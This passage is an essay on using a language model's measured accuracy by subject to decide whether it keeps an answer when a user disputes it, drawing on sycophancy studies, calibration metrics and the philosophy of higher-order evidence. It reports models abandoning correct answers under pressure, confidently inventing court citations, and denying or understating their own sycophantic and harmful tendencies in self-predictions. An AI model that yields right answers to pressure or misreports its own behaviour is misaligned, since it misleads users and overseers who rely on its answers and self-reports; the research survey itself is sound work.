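# Using a Language Model's Measured Accuracy by Subject to Decide When It Should Hold Its Answer

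## The problem: when a user says the answer is wrong

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage, and companies offer them to the public as assistants that answer questions. Users often dispute those answers. When a user says an answer is wrong (pushback), the model can keep the answer (holding firm), give it up or lower its confidence in it (yielding), or check it.

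Suppose a student asks a model for the main product when hydrogen bromide adds to 1-methylcyclohexene, and the model names 1-bromo-1-methylcyclohexane. The student then asks for an appeals-court decision that supports some point of contract law, and the model gives a case name, a volume and a page. When the student asks how sure it is, the model gives each answer a 70% chance of being correct. The student replies "That is wrong" to both, without giving a reason or a source.

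The two exchanges differ only in subject. But suppose someone has tested this model on many questions of both kinds and found that it gets nine in ten such reactions right and only half of its citations. That person would want the model to keep its answer about the bromide, and to look up the case before saying anything more about it. The problem with citations is real. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) cites tests in which leading models presented invented court decisions with complete confidence.

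### Two errors, and the trade between them

When a user says an answer is wrong, the model can err by abandoning a right answer or by defending a wrong one. Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, has mostly counted the first error. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that the standard score, a single "flip rate" per model, does not distinguish abandoning a right answer from correcting a wrong one.

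In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical ones to GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then sent rebuttals that argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. Of 15,345 usable replies, 14.66% changed a right answer to a wrong one and 43.52% changed a wrong answer to the right one.

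These are old models, and both percentages are shares of all replies, so neither gives the chance that a model abandons a right answer or corrects a wrong one. The design also favors yielding, because the simulated user had the right answer every time the model had a wrong one. The results differed by subject. In mathematics, 4,853 replies moved to a right answer and 531 to a wrong one, about nine to one. In medicine, the counts were 1,826 and 1,719. The models may have reacted differently to the two subjects, or they may just have had more wrong answers to correct in mathematics. We can't tell which from the counts. Either way, a rule of never yielding would have left the models with 4,322 fewer right answers in mathematics, but only 107 fewer in medicine.

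Newer models are much harder to push off plain facts. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, pressed a wrong answer on eight current models for three turns running, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. The models conceded well-established facts in 1.3% of conversations. On logic puzzles where refuting the user's answer takes many clues, they gave way in 29.7%, and that figure hides a sharp divide: 3.5% where the model could solve the puzzle by itself, 35.5% where it could not. Two of the eight also ran with maximum reasoning, and neither conceded a single puzzle. So what remains of the problem sits mostly where the model has no good way to verify the claim. (Tone is a poor guide to any of this. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, found that 14 models validated the user in 85% of replies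 to a challenge while keeping their original claim in 65%.)

Training models to yield less reduces sycophancy, but it can also make them less willing to accept valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes a test on 1,000 questions that models had got wrong, in which a hesitant user offered the correct answer. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted it only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure without evidence on a fact-checking dataset. It yielded 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers after seeing a relevant passage 48.9 to 53.7 points less often, depending on who seemed to supply the passage. The same training improved both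 behaviours on questions about obscure people and things, so the damage is common but not inevitable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern across frontier models that had not been given such training, where the model that followed users less also followed credible sources less.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, offer a persuasive explanation of why a model that is told to resist wrong objections also rejects good corrections. They tested 23 open models against the opinions of other models, not of users. A model can't tell from the exchange alone whether a confident voice is right or wrong, so an instruction to stand firm tilts it toward its own answer in both cases. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the strongest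 published instruction they tried saved 7.9 points' worth of right answers and lost 15.3 points' worth of good corrections. To improve on both, the model needs information from outside the exchange, which it can sometimes get by working through the problem. Step-by-step reasoning raised both scores, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on subjects where an answer can be derived, but moved neither on subjects that depend on recall. The student's model can rework the addition of hydrogen bromide from the mechanism, but it can't derive a page number.

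### When pushback helps

The effect of pushback on a model's accuracy also depends on how often its first answers are right, as Lee (2026) shows in *Room to Reconsider*. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *k* the rate at which the model abandons right answers after a challenge, and *c* the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. Corrected answers add (1 − *a*)*c* to accuracy, and abandoned ones subtract *ak*. Challenges raise accuracy overall exactly when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*).

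Lee measured these rates on four small open models, following every answer with the line "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a full reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers on MMLU and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which puts the break-even point at 76% accuracy. The model's first-answer accuracy was below that, at 66%, and the challenge raised it by 5.7 points. When Lee cut replies off after 96 tokens (word fragments), the correction rate fell to 12.3% and the challenge no longer improved accuracy. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) reports that in the smallest models a challenge overturns right answers at three to five times the rate at which it corrects wrong ones, and that the gap closes at around 7 to 8 billion parameters.

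At Qwen3-4B's rates of abandoning correct answers and repairing wrong ones, challenging every answer would lower the student's 90% accuracy in chemistry by about 8 points and raise the 50% accuracy on citations by about 15. These figures are only illustrations, because the real rates will differ between subjects, but the same tendency to change answers under pushback lowers accuracy in one subject and raises it in another.

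### Scoring confidence

The model's own confidence may not be enough to decide whether it should hold its answer. The 70% it gave the student is an item-level confidence, its estimated probability that one particular answer is correct. Researchers score such estimates in several ways, each measuring something different.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a model gives twenty answers with 70% confidence and fourteen are right, it is perfectly calibrated at that level.

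*Expected calibration error* summarizes the mismatch in one number, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes the version usually used in machine learning. This version groups answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets six right in each group, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) shows that the result depends on the choice of bins. A model can also get an error of zero by always stating its overall success rate.

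The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If a model gives two answers at 0.7 and only one is right, the squared differences are 0.09 and 0.49, and the Brier score is 0.29.

*Discrimination* is the ability of a confidence score to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is commonly measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and one wrong answer has 0.7, two of the three right-wrong pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Subtracting 0.2 from every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but could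 make calibration much worse.

Now give the student's model ten chemistry questions and ten citation questions. It attaches 0.7 to every answer, and gets nine right in chemistry and five in law. Fourteen out of twenty is 70%, so its calibration looks flawless, while in fact it is 20 points too modest about chemistry and 20 points too sure about law. Compare what happens if it states its accuracy in each subject instead, counting ties as half in the AUROC:

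| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 in chemistry, 0.5 in law | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The improvement comes from the subject alone. (The example cheats a little, because it takes the accuracies from the very answers it scores; in practice they would have to come from other questions.)

Real models do better than a flat 0.7, but they still have to withhold many right answers to avoid wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model with typical discrimination (an AUROC of 0.71) and finds that cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% means withholding 52% of its right answers. Developers also publish little that would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet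 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results.

### The same quarrel in philosophy

Philosophers have long debated a case similar to the student's, in which two people who seem equally informed and equally able reach opposite conclusions and then learn that they disagree.

*Conciliationism* is the view that such a disagreement should typically make both people much less confident, because it is evidence of a mistake and neither has independent grounds for thinking the other made it. On the best-known version, the Equal Weight View, each person should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. *Steadfastness* is the view that a person may typically remain as confident as before. Some of its defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, appeal to insight or experience that a person cannot fully share; others think the same evidence can allow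 more than one reasonable opinion. Justin (2025) defends conciliationism in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, while acknowledging that someone has already declared the view defeated.

Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* describes two cases that resemble a dispute between a user and a language model. In the first, two friends have split restaurant bills in their heads for years. Whenever they disagreed, they checked with a calculator, and each has turned out right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45. Many people agree that the first friend should now think $45 about as likely as $43. In the second case, the first friend has worked the sum repeatedly on paper and with a well-tested calculator. Many think this friend should lower their confidence in $43 only a little, if at all, even though the other friend seems to have used a calculator too. Both reactions depend on reliability,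 which in the first case is shown by the friends' record over the years, a form of what philosophers call higher-order evidence.

An important flaw in the analogy is that the friends' score covers both of them, and only the evenings when they disagreed. A model's test results cover all sorts of questions that nobody disputed, and they don't measure the user's accuracy.

### The proposal

The proposal can now be put exactly. *When a user disputes an answer, the measured accuracy of this model on that class of question sets how firmly the model holds by default, and evidence about the particular question then adjusts the default up or down.*

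A domain is a class of questions grouped by subject, question type or both. The model's accuracy record is the share of questions it has answered correctly in a domain, together with the number of questions measured, since 900 correct out of 1,000 is stronger evidence than nine out of ten. The default is how the model responds when the user says only "That is wrong". In chemistry, the student's model would keep its answer and explain the mechanism; on the citation, it would say that it often gets these wrong and search for the case. The adjustment accounts for everything specific to the dispute, including the model's item-level confidence, the result of a check, and any reason the user gives. A link to a court database showing no such case should make the model withdraw the citation regardless of its accuracy record, and a good argument about the reaction mechanism should count against its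 chemistry answer too.

A model's accuracy record is the same for every answer in a subject, so it cannot identify the one reaction in ten that the model got wrong. A designer can use the record to make the model more resistant to users' objections in chemistry and more open to them in law, but Hussain and Nielbo's trade-off between resistance and openness remains unchanged within each subject. Only evidence about the question itself can improve that trade-off.

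Whether this is worth building depends partly on whether models' confidence already reflects their accuracy in each subject. It may, to some degree, since Hussain and Nielbo found that models yielded less to wrong peers in subjects where they were more accurate. If a model's confidence already dropped far enough whenever it cited a case, a record of its accuracy would add nothing. Where confidence doesn't reflect accuracy, a developer could train the model to recognize its weak subjects, build another system to predict when it is right, or give it its own accuracy record during a conversation. The record would probably not help a model that is already less confident in its weak subjects but still gives in at the first objection, though it might help a model whose confidence doesn't vary this way.

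## What an accuracy record is evidence of

Whether a court decision exists doesn't depend on a model's mistakes about other decisions. So it isn't obvious why a 50% accuracy record on citations should lower the model's confidence that a particular decision exists. Philosophers have debated a version of this puzzle since about 2005 without settling it.

Epistemologists usually start by distinguishing two kinds of evidence. *First-order evidence* bears directly on the question asked, like the mechanism of a reaction or a page from a volume of law reports. *Higher-order evidence* bears on how well someone has judged the first-order evidence, or can judge it. Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* includes in the second kind evidence about what evidence a person has, how strongly it supports a conclusion, and the person's capacity to assess it. A language model's accuracy record is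 higher-order evidence about its capacity to assess the evidence in a subject.

### Anton and the mushrooms

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, describe an anesthesiologist, Anton, who must choose between two doses, A and B. Anton works through some complicated medical evidence and becomes highly confident that B is right. He has reasoned correctly. Then Sam, the hospital's chef, rushes in and confesses to having put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors in that condition, judging this kind of evidence, pick the right dose only 60% of the time. (Sam is mistaken, as it happens, and the mushrooms were ordinary porcini. But neither man has any reason to suspect that.)

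The patient's age and weight are first-order evidence, and they favor B as strongly as they did before. Sam's confession is higher-order evidence. It isn't about the patient, but it would be strange for Anton to ignore it, because he would have to think something like "I've eaten the mushrooms, but they can't have affected me, because B is the right dose."

*Calibrationism* is the view that Anton's confidence should match the reliability he has reason to expect of himself, which here is 0.6. At that confidence he still thinks B is more likely than A, so he has reason to get a colleague to check but no reason to inject A.

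Reliability in this sense is a propensity to answer correctly, and a model's accuracy record is only evidence of it. Sliwa and Horowitz take this idea of reliability from Roger White, who points out that a good thermometer could, by a fluke, give mostly wrong readings. Someone unsure of their own reliability should average the possible values, weighting each by how likely it is. For example, if a model is equally likely to be 50% or 70% reliable on some kind of question, its expected reliability is 60%. Reliability also depends on the situation, so a record is only useful if the tested questions resemble the disputed one.

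The estimate must also be independent of the reasoning in dispute. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, gives the example of Alison, who deduces a conclusion from two premises she is sure of. She then learns that Ben, who is at least as good at such puzzles, accepts the premises but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. Alison could reply that the premises are true, so the conclusion is true, so Ben is wrong this time. Her argument is valid, but it relies on the deduction that Ben disputes. A model that rereads its own derivation, finds it convincing and concludes that the user must be wrong is reasoning in much the same way.

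An accuracy record avoids this problem because it comes from other questions, provided that the model didn't mark its own answers. Sliwa and Horowitz show that if Anton stayed highly confident of every dose he worked out, he could count them all as correct and conclude from his perfect score that the mushrooms had never affected him.

### Which answer gets the 60%?

Sliwa and Horowitz compare two versions of calibrationism. Under *Guess Calibration*, which they take from White, a person who concludes that P should have a confidence in P equal to their expected reliability. Under *Evidential Calibration*, which they defend, a person whose evidence favors P over not-P should have a confidence in P equal to the expected reliability of their educated guess that P. If the expected reliability is 0.6, Guess Calibration assigns 0.6 confidence to the answer the person reached, while Evidential Calibration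 assigns it to the answer the evidence favors.

The two principles disagree about Anton's colleague Anna, who misreads the same evidence and concludes that A is right. Sam tells her about the mushrooms too. Under Guess Calibration, Anna's 0.6 confidence in A is as rational as Anton's 0.6 confidence in B. Sliwa and Horowitz find this unacceptable, since Anton read the evidence correctly and Anna didn't. Under Evidential Calibration, both doctors should be 0.6 confident in B.

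A language model can fill both roles, because two runs on the same question may give different answers. Suppose a model has correctly answered 60% of questions about which of two products a reaction mainly yields. On a new question of this kind, one run derives the right product and another derives the wrong one. Under Guess Calibration, each run should assign a probability of 0.6 to the product it derived. Under Evidential Calibration, both should assign 0.6 to the right product, so the mistaken run should give its own answer only 0.4.

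Nobody could program that difference into the model, though. To put 0.6 on the product the evidence favors, the model must work out which product that is, and its best attempt is the answer it already has. Both runs would therefore end up following Guess Calibration. Evidential Calibration is still useful for judging the result, because the mistaken run fails that standard for its chemistry, however low its confidence. A developer who looked only at calibration might accept a model that reasons badly as long as it reports suitably low confidence.

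Neither principle takes account of how strong the first-order evidence is. If Anton's expected reliability is 60%, his confidence should be 0.6 whether the medical evidence supports B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz discuss this as an objection to their own view. They reply that strong evidence gives no special protection against doubts about one's reliability, because a correct calculation supports its result as strongly as anything can, yet doubts about one's arithmetic undermine confidence in that result just as easily. Their reply seems right about Anton, but a developer who applied the same reasoning to a model with one accuracy figure per subject would have to treat a two-step derivation and a twenty-step one alike.

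### Treating oneself as a thermometer

Christensen's approach is less crude. In the *Simple Thermometer Model*, a person treats their initial confidence as an instrument reading. They set aside the reasoning that led to their conclusion and ask how likely the conclusion is, given the reading and everything they know about the instrument. In Christensen's example, Carmen solves a logic puzzle and then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes her get such puzzles wrong 20% of the time. She should end up about 0.8 confident in her answer.

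A person may know how an instrument's error varies with conditions, rather than just a single number for it. A thermometer may read too high in direct sunlight or too low in the cold. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.6 before a picnic, and knows that hoping for dry weather lowers her estimates, she should raise the figure. An accuracy record of this kind would show how often the model is right in chemistry when it is 95% confident, and how often when it is 60% confident.

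Christensen accepts that someone can follow the Simple Thermometer Model and still have an irrational belief. Dan takes the same drug as Carmen, gets the puzzle backwards, and lowers his confidence in his wrong answer to 0.8. He properly treats himself as a thermometer, but he is a bad one. So Christensen also proposes an *Idealized Thermometer Model*, which starts from the confidence that the first-order evidence warrants rather than the confidence the person formed. Unlike Evidential Calibration, it takes the strength of that evidence into account. It also covers a person who hears about the drug before seeing the puzzle, and so never forms an undrugged opinion to correct. A language model whose instructions include its accuracy record is in roughly that position, because it receives the record before the user has typed anything.

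These models make most sense if reliability means accuracy. Christensen notes that philosophers who write about disagreement between "peers" have used the word in two senses, and at least one of Christensen's earlier papers confused them. Two people are accuracy peers if they are equally likely to be right, and rationality peers if they respond equally well to their evidence. A language model that reasons flawlessly from out-of-date training data could be a user's rationality peer while being right much less often, and one that has memorized the answers could be right every time without reasoning at all.

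A test score measures accuracy and is only indirect evidence of rationality. The difference matters because some philosophers define higher-order evidence as evidence about whether a belief is rational, as Ye points out in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*. But accuracy is what matters when deciding whether to keep an answer. Christensen even argues that a sign that a belief is irrational is a reason to change it only insofar as some other belief would probably be more accurate. If a drug made people reach the opposite of the right conclusion 99% of the time, they should believe the opposite of whatever they concluded. Similarly, if a model got only 1% of yes-or-no questions right, reversing its answers would make 99% of them right. On open-ended questions, the same record would show that the model's answer was probably wrong, but not which answer was right.

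### The case for trusting a correct derivation

Opponents of calibrationism think that it disregards good reasoning. On the *right-reasons* view, a correct derivation supports its conclusion just as strongly whatever the reasoner learns about their own reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents an argument for this view using the example of a pilot, Aisha, who works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the pilot noticing. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

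Suppose Aisha's instrument readings entail that she has enough fuel. She still has those readings after she learns her altitude, so her total evidence still entails it. If rationality requires her to believe what her evidence entails, she should keep believing that she has enough fuel. A calibrationist thinks she should suspend judgment anyway, and so has to say that rationality requires her to break one of its own rules. Christensen more or less accepts this, and thinks such conflicts arise for any view that takes higher-order evidence seriously.

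If the right-reasons view is correct, a model that derived the right product has no reason to lower its confidence because of a 60% record. If it derived the wrong product, it should change its answer because of the chemistry, not the record. This is a coherent standard for judging a reasoner, but it is useless as advice to a model that can't tell whether it derived the right product.

Some philosophers try to account for both kinds of evidence by letting each affect a different belief. On this *level-splitting* view, Aisha should stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence. A model could likewise state its answer without hedging and add that its reasoning on such questions is often unsound. Sliwa and Horowitz object that if Anton thought this way, he would go ahead with the injection while admitting that his confidence was unjustified.

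Thomas Kelly once defended something close to the right-reasons view about disagreement, but later retreated from it. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and correctly recognizes the proof as sound. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently judges it unsound. Kelly thinks she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of the proof, even though she is right.

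Kelly instead proposes the *Total Evidence View*, which says that what a person should believe depends on the first-order and higher-order evidence together, and that neither kind always outweighs the other. Disagreement from enough independent critics can outweigh a sound proof. But if one of the friends splitting the restaurant bill says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can dismiss the answer. On this view, a 60% record counts against the model's derivation, but a short and obvious derivation might still justify a confidence well above 0.6.

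Kelly argues that a person's verdict shouldn't override the evidence behind it, using the example of a machine built to predict rain. When the machine enters a certain state, rain follows 70% of the time, which is also about how often Kelly's imagined forecaster is right. The forecaster would weigh the machine's state along with all the other evidence about the weather. By the same reasoning, a human opinion with the same record should be weighed with that evidence rather than replace it.

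The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that the forecaster has to interpret the clouds with the same judgment that is right 70% of the time. Christensen makes a related point about proofs. A valid deduction from premises that are certain already supports its conclusion as strongly as possible, so if people could count it at full strength, no fact about drugs or track records would ever outweigh it. Even the Total Evidence View needs some independent estimate of how likely the reasoner is to have made a mistake. Kelly also offers no general rule for weighing the two kinds of evidence and doubts that one exists, which leaves a developer with little to implement.

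In the dissertation *Planning for Failure*, Robert Steel opposes the right-reasons view, arguing that people should adopt the confidence indicated by the higher-order evidence alone, whatever the first-order evidence supports. If a model's only higher-order evidence were one accuracy percentage for all of chemistry, it would be equally confident of every chemistry answer. But higher-order evidence could also include the length of the derivation, or whether a second run agreed. The more of these facts a developer measures, the less Steel's view differs in practice from Kelly's, since short and obvious derivations would have better records, which would justify more confidence.

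### Evidence that works both ways

All of these views assume that people can tell the two kinds of evidence apart. Hedden and Dorst (2021) argue in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence* that they usually can't. Suppose someone sees wood shavings on the floor of Roger's office and wonders whether he carves wood there. They may be unsure how strongly the shavings support this, since shavings could also come in on a pair of boots. Learning that the support was strong would make them more confident that Roger carves there. If learning one thing makes a second more likely, then learning the second also makes the first more likely. So discovering that Roger does carve there is evidence that the shavings strongly supported it, which makes the discovery evidence about evidence, and therefore higher-order.

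Hedden and Dorst compare this to testing a coin. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 90% of the time. The chance of heads is then 0.7. A flip that lands heads shows the result and is also evidence about the coin, since it raises the probability that the coin is biased from 0.5 to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64.

Hedden and Dorst conclude that people should classify the ways evidence supports a claim, not the pieces of evidence. When a database search fails to find the case that the student's model cited, the result counts directly against the citation. It also suggests that the model had weak grounds for the citation, which is a second reason to doubt it. A system that recorded these as separate findings and added them up could count one search twice. Hedden and Dorst's argument makes it harder to insist that accuracy records need special rules, but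 it doesn't show that the records are worthless.

### The best plan to make and the best plan to carry out

*An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) answers the complaint about discarding good reasoning, but first concedes most of it. Suppose Aisha's instruments support the right conclusion about her fuel to degree 0.99. If she carried out the steadfast policy of believing what they support, whether or not she had hypoxia, she would almost always have 0.99 confidence in the truth. She would lose that accuracy by dropping to 0.5. Philosophers who derive the rules of rational belief from accuracy normally rank policies by how accurate a person would be if they carried them out, and Schoenfield proves that the steadfast policy ranks highest by this measure.

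But adopting a plan doesn't guarantee carrying it out. Schoenfield observes that a holiday on the moon would be more exciting than a camping trip, but anyone who plans one will probably stay at home. If Aisha plans to be 0.99 confident in whatever her instruments support, then at that altitude she will be 0.99 confident in whatever she *thinks* they support, and she will be wrong half the time. Planning to be 0.5 confident gives better results on average.

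The Brier score shows why. Let *r* be the chance that the reasoner's answer is right, and *x* the confidence that the plan attaches to it. The expected score is

*r*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *r*)*x*² = (*x* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The choice of *x* affects only (*x* − *r*)², which is zero when *x* equals *r*. Any other confidence makes the expected score worse. Schoenfield proves the same result for every strictly proper measure of accuracy, meaning one on which each probability expects itself to do better than any alternative. For a model with 60% reliability, the scores come out as follows (lower is better):

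| Planned confidence | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Calibrating from 0.99 to 0.6 confidence does penalize good reasoning, since the score on right answers worsens from almost 0 to 0.16, but the score on wrong answers improves from 0.98 to 0.36. A compromise confidence of 0.8, which the Total Evidence View might recommend, scores better overall than 0.99 but worse than 0.6.

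A developer who builds a rule into a model is making a plan. "Keep the answer whenever the derivation is correct" would be a good rule if the model could follow it, but the model would actually keep its answer whenever the derivation looked correct to it. The developer can accept this without refuting the right-reasons view. The run that got the chemistry right may have been entitled to 0.99, but the developer has to choose one rule for both runs before either happens. Topey's *Best Laid Plans* discusses the principle at issue, that the rational plan is the one with the best results when followed, and notes that both Steel and Schoenfield have challenged it.

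Schoenfield's proof assumes that the reasoner can carry out the calibrating plan, which might not be true of a language model. Schoenfield stipulates that hypoxia leaves this ability intact, but a model given its 60% accuracy record may still express certainty. Telling that model to calibrate would be recommending a plan it can't carry out. A developer could avoid this problem by having a separate program apply the record.

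The other assumption is that nothing available to the planner distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and a checking tool passes 50 of them. If 45 of the passed answers are right and only 15 of the others are, the best plan is to assign a confidence of 0.9 to answers that pass and 0.3 to answers that fail, which lowers the average Brier score from 0.24 to 0.15. The model's confidence should therefore match its reliability given everything the system can detect about the answer. The subject's overall 60% is the right figure only when the system has no further information about whether the answer is right.

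## Whether models know which subjects they are weak in

An accuracy record is worth supplying only if the model's confidence doesn't already reflect it. A model can "know where it is weak" in three senses, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

A model *ranks its answers* if it gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones. It *knows its average* if it can say what share of its answers in a subject are right. It *knows where its confidence misleads*, an ability called meta-calibration, if it can tell in which subjects its confidence is too high or too low.

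Suppose the student's model cites ten cases, giving a confidence of 0.9 to each of the five real ones and 0.7 to each of the five it invented. It has ranked every real case above every invented one, but its average confidence is 0.8 and only half the citations are real. If someone asks how many of its citations are usually real and it replies "about half", it has also estimated its average accuracy correctly. It could still give the next batch an average confidence of 0.8. To recognize that it is overconfident, it would have to compare its accuracy estimate with its confidence figures and find that the figures for case law are about 30 points too high.

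When a user objects, good ranking helps the model choose which citations to defend, and knowing its average accuracy helps it decide how firmly to defend a typical one. Meta-calibration is harder to observe, because a model that knew its confidence was too high could lower it, which would remove the error. It shows up only when two of the model's outputs disagree, such as its confidence in each answer and its estimate of its accuracy in the subject as a whole. The experiments below mostly test ranking and averages, and none has a model predict its own calibration error.

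### Predicting one's own results

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They ran nine evaluations, covering accuracy, sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating for points, lying under pressure, use of forbidden tools, breaches of an airline's policy, handing customers over to a human, and extreme acts such as blackmail. They tested nine models but counted them as twelve, because they ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning.

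Three of the evaluations, including those for accuracy and sycophancy, measure a separate rate for each subject. For accuracy, each model answered 20 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For sycophancy, a simulated user insisted on a different option for the same questions, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Predictions of these rates from several sources were then correlated with the measured rates across 23 held-out subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the results, and a source that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero.

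| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| The model, given its own measured rates in other subjects | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| An outside model, given those same rates | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| The model, given the actual test questions | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| The model, given the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.40 | 0.43 |
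| The average measured rate of the other models | 0.83 | 0.67 |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions were almost unrelated to their results. For sycophancy, this is partly because the models denied that they would give in. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject. Denial is a less likely explanation for the poor predictions of accuracy, because the models underestimated their accuracy by 8 points on average.

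Giving a model its measured history helped it predict its sycophancy but hardly helped it predict its accuracy. The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, used the same history about as well on sycophancy and somewhat better on accuracy. In a further test, models reading their own histories did no better (0.24) than models reading one another's (0.25). The record is therefore useful as data, but a developer could just as well give it to a separate program. Coverage also matters, because a model's scores in 34 subjects did little to predict its scores in the other 23.

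Seeing the actual questions helped most, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking about "you" (0.28 and 0.24 respectively over all nine evaluations). The wording did affect the rates models predicted. When they had only a description, models predicted rates about 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on behaviours where a high rate is harmful. Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of smaller models, though the uncertainty was wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

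### Why the result on accuracy is hard to read

It is tempting to conclude that models have no private knowledge of their weak subjects. The accuracy results can't show that, because the models had so few weak subjects of their own. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to one model as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that sampling noise would allow. For accuracy the result is about 0.04. In other words, about 96% of the reliable variation from subject to subject is common to all the models, which find the same subjects hard. A model with perfect insight into its own peculiarities would have almost nothing to report. On sycophancy the specific share is larger, so the failure there is better evidence that self-knowledge is missing.

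Even given the small share, 0.06 is a poor result. A model could have done well on this test with a rough idea of which subjects are hard for language models, without any insight into itself, but the models either lacked that idea or didn't use it. When the researchers asked models about one another by name, all five other models predicted Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by subject better (0.29 to 0.50) than Llama predicted its own (0.07).

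The 0.83 is probably a little too high as a target. Every model answered the same 20 questions in each subject, so an unusually hard set would have lowered all their scores together, and nobody could have foreseen that from a description. Models that saw the questions are a fairer comparison, and they still reached only 0.43. Their task also required more than introspection, because a model had to foresee its answer and then judge whether that answer was right.

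Because models share this pattern, a developer can use other models' results as a decent guide to the order of a new model's subjects from strong to weak. But the developer can't tell from those results how accurate the new model is in each subject, and the right default response to pushback depends on whether the model gets 50% or 80% of its citations right.

### What happens after training on the record

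Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train four models to predict their own bias toward answering "yes". They fine-tuned each model on records of how often it had answered "yes" to various families of questions, then tested its predictions on families not in those records. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predicted and actual bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also shifted the bias itself, by an average of 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma-4-31B.

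The model that comes out of training is therefore not quite the one that the record describes. Anyone who trains a model on its own results has to measure it again afterwards, and if they then train on the new results, they may have to measure it a third time. (Gemma came close to settling down after one round.)

The new skill also did not consistently help models predict their accuracy or sycophancy by subject. A second kind of training, in which models learned to predict features of their next reply, raised Llama's success at that task from 46% to 74% but did not change how well it predicted its general behaviour. Neither experiment trained a model on whether its answers were right, which is a more direct approach to the problem.

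### Ranking individual answers

A model that can't describe its record of accuracy might still be able to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer particular questions from six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge its chances on a question before attempting it, and to do so better than it could from a sense of difficulty it shares with other models.

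For each benchmark they picked one or two models of middling accuracy and confidence, and asked them about every question 20 times. The share of "yes" replies served as the model's confidence. They compared it with the pooled confidence of all the models, each asked once, and scored how well each of the two ranked the chosen model's answers:

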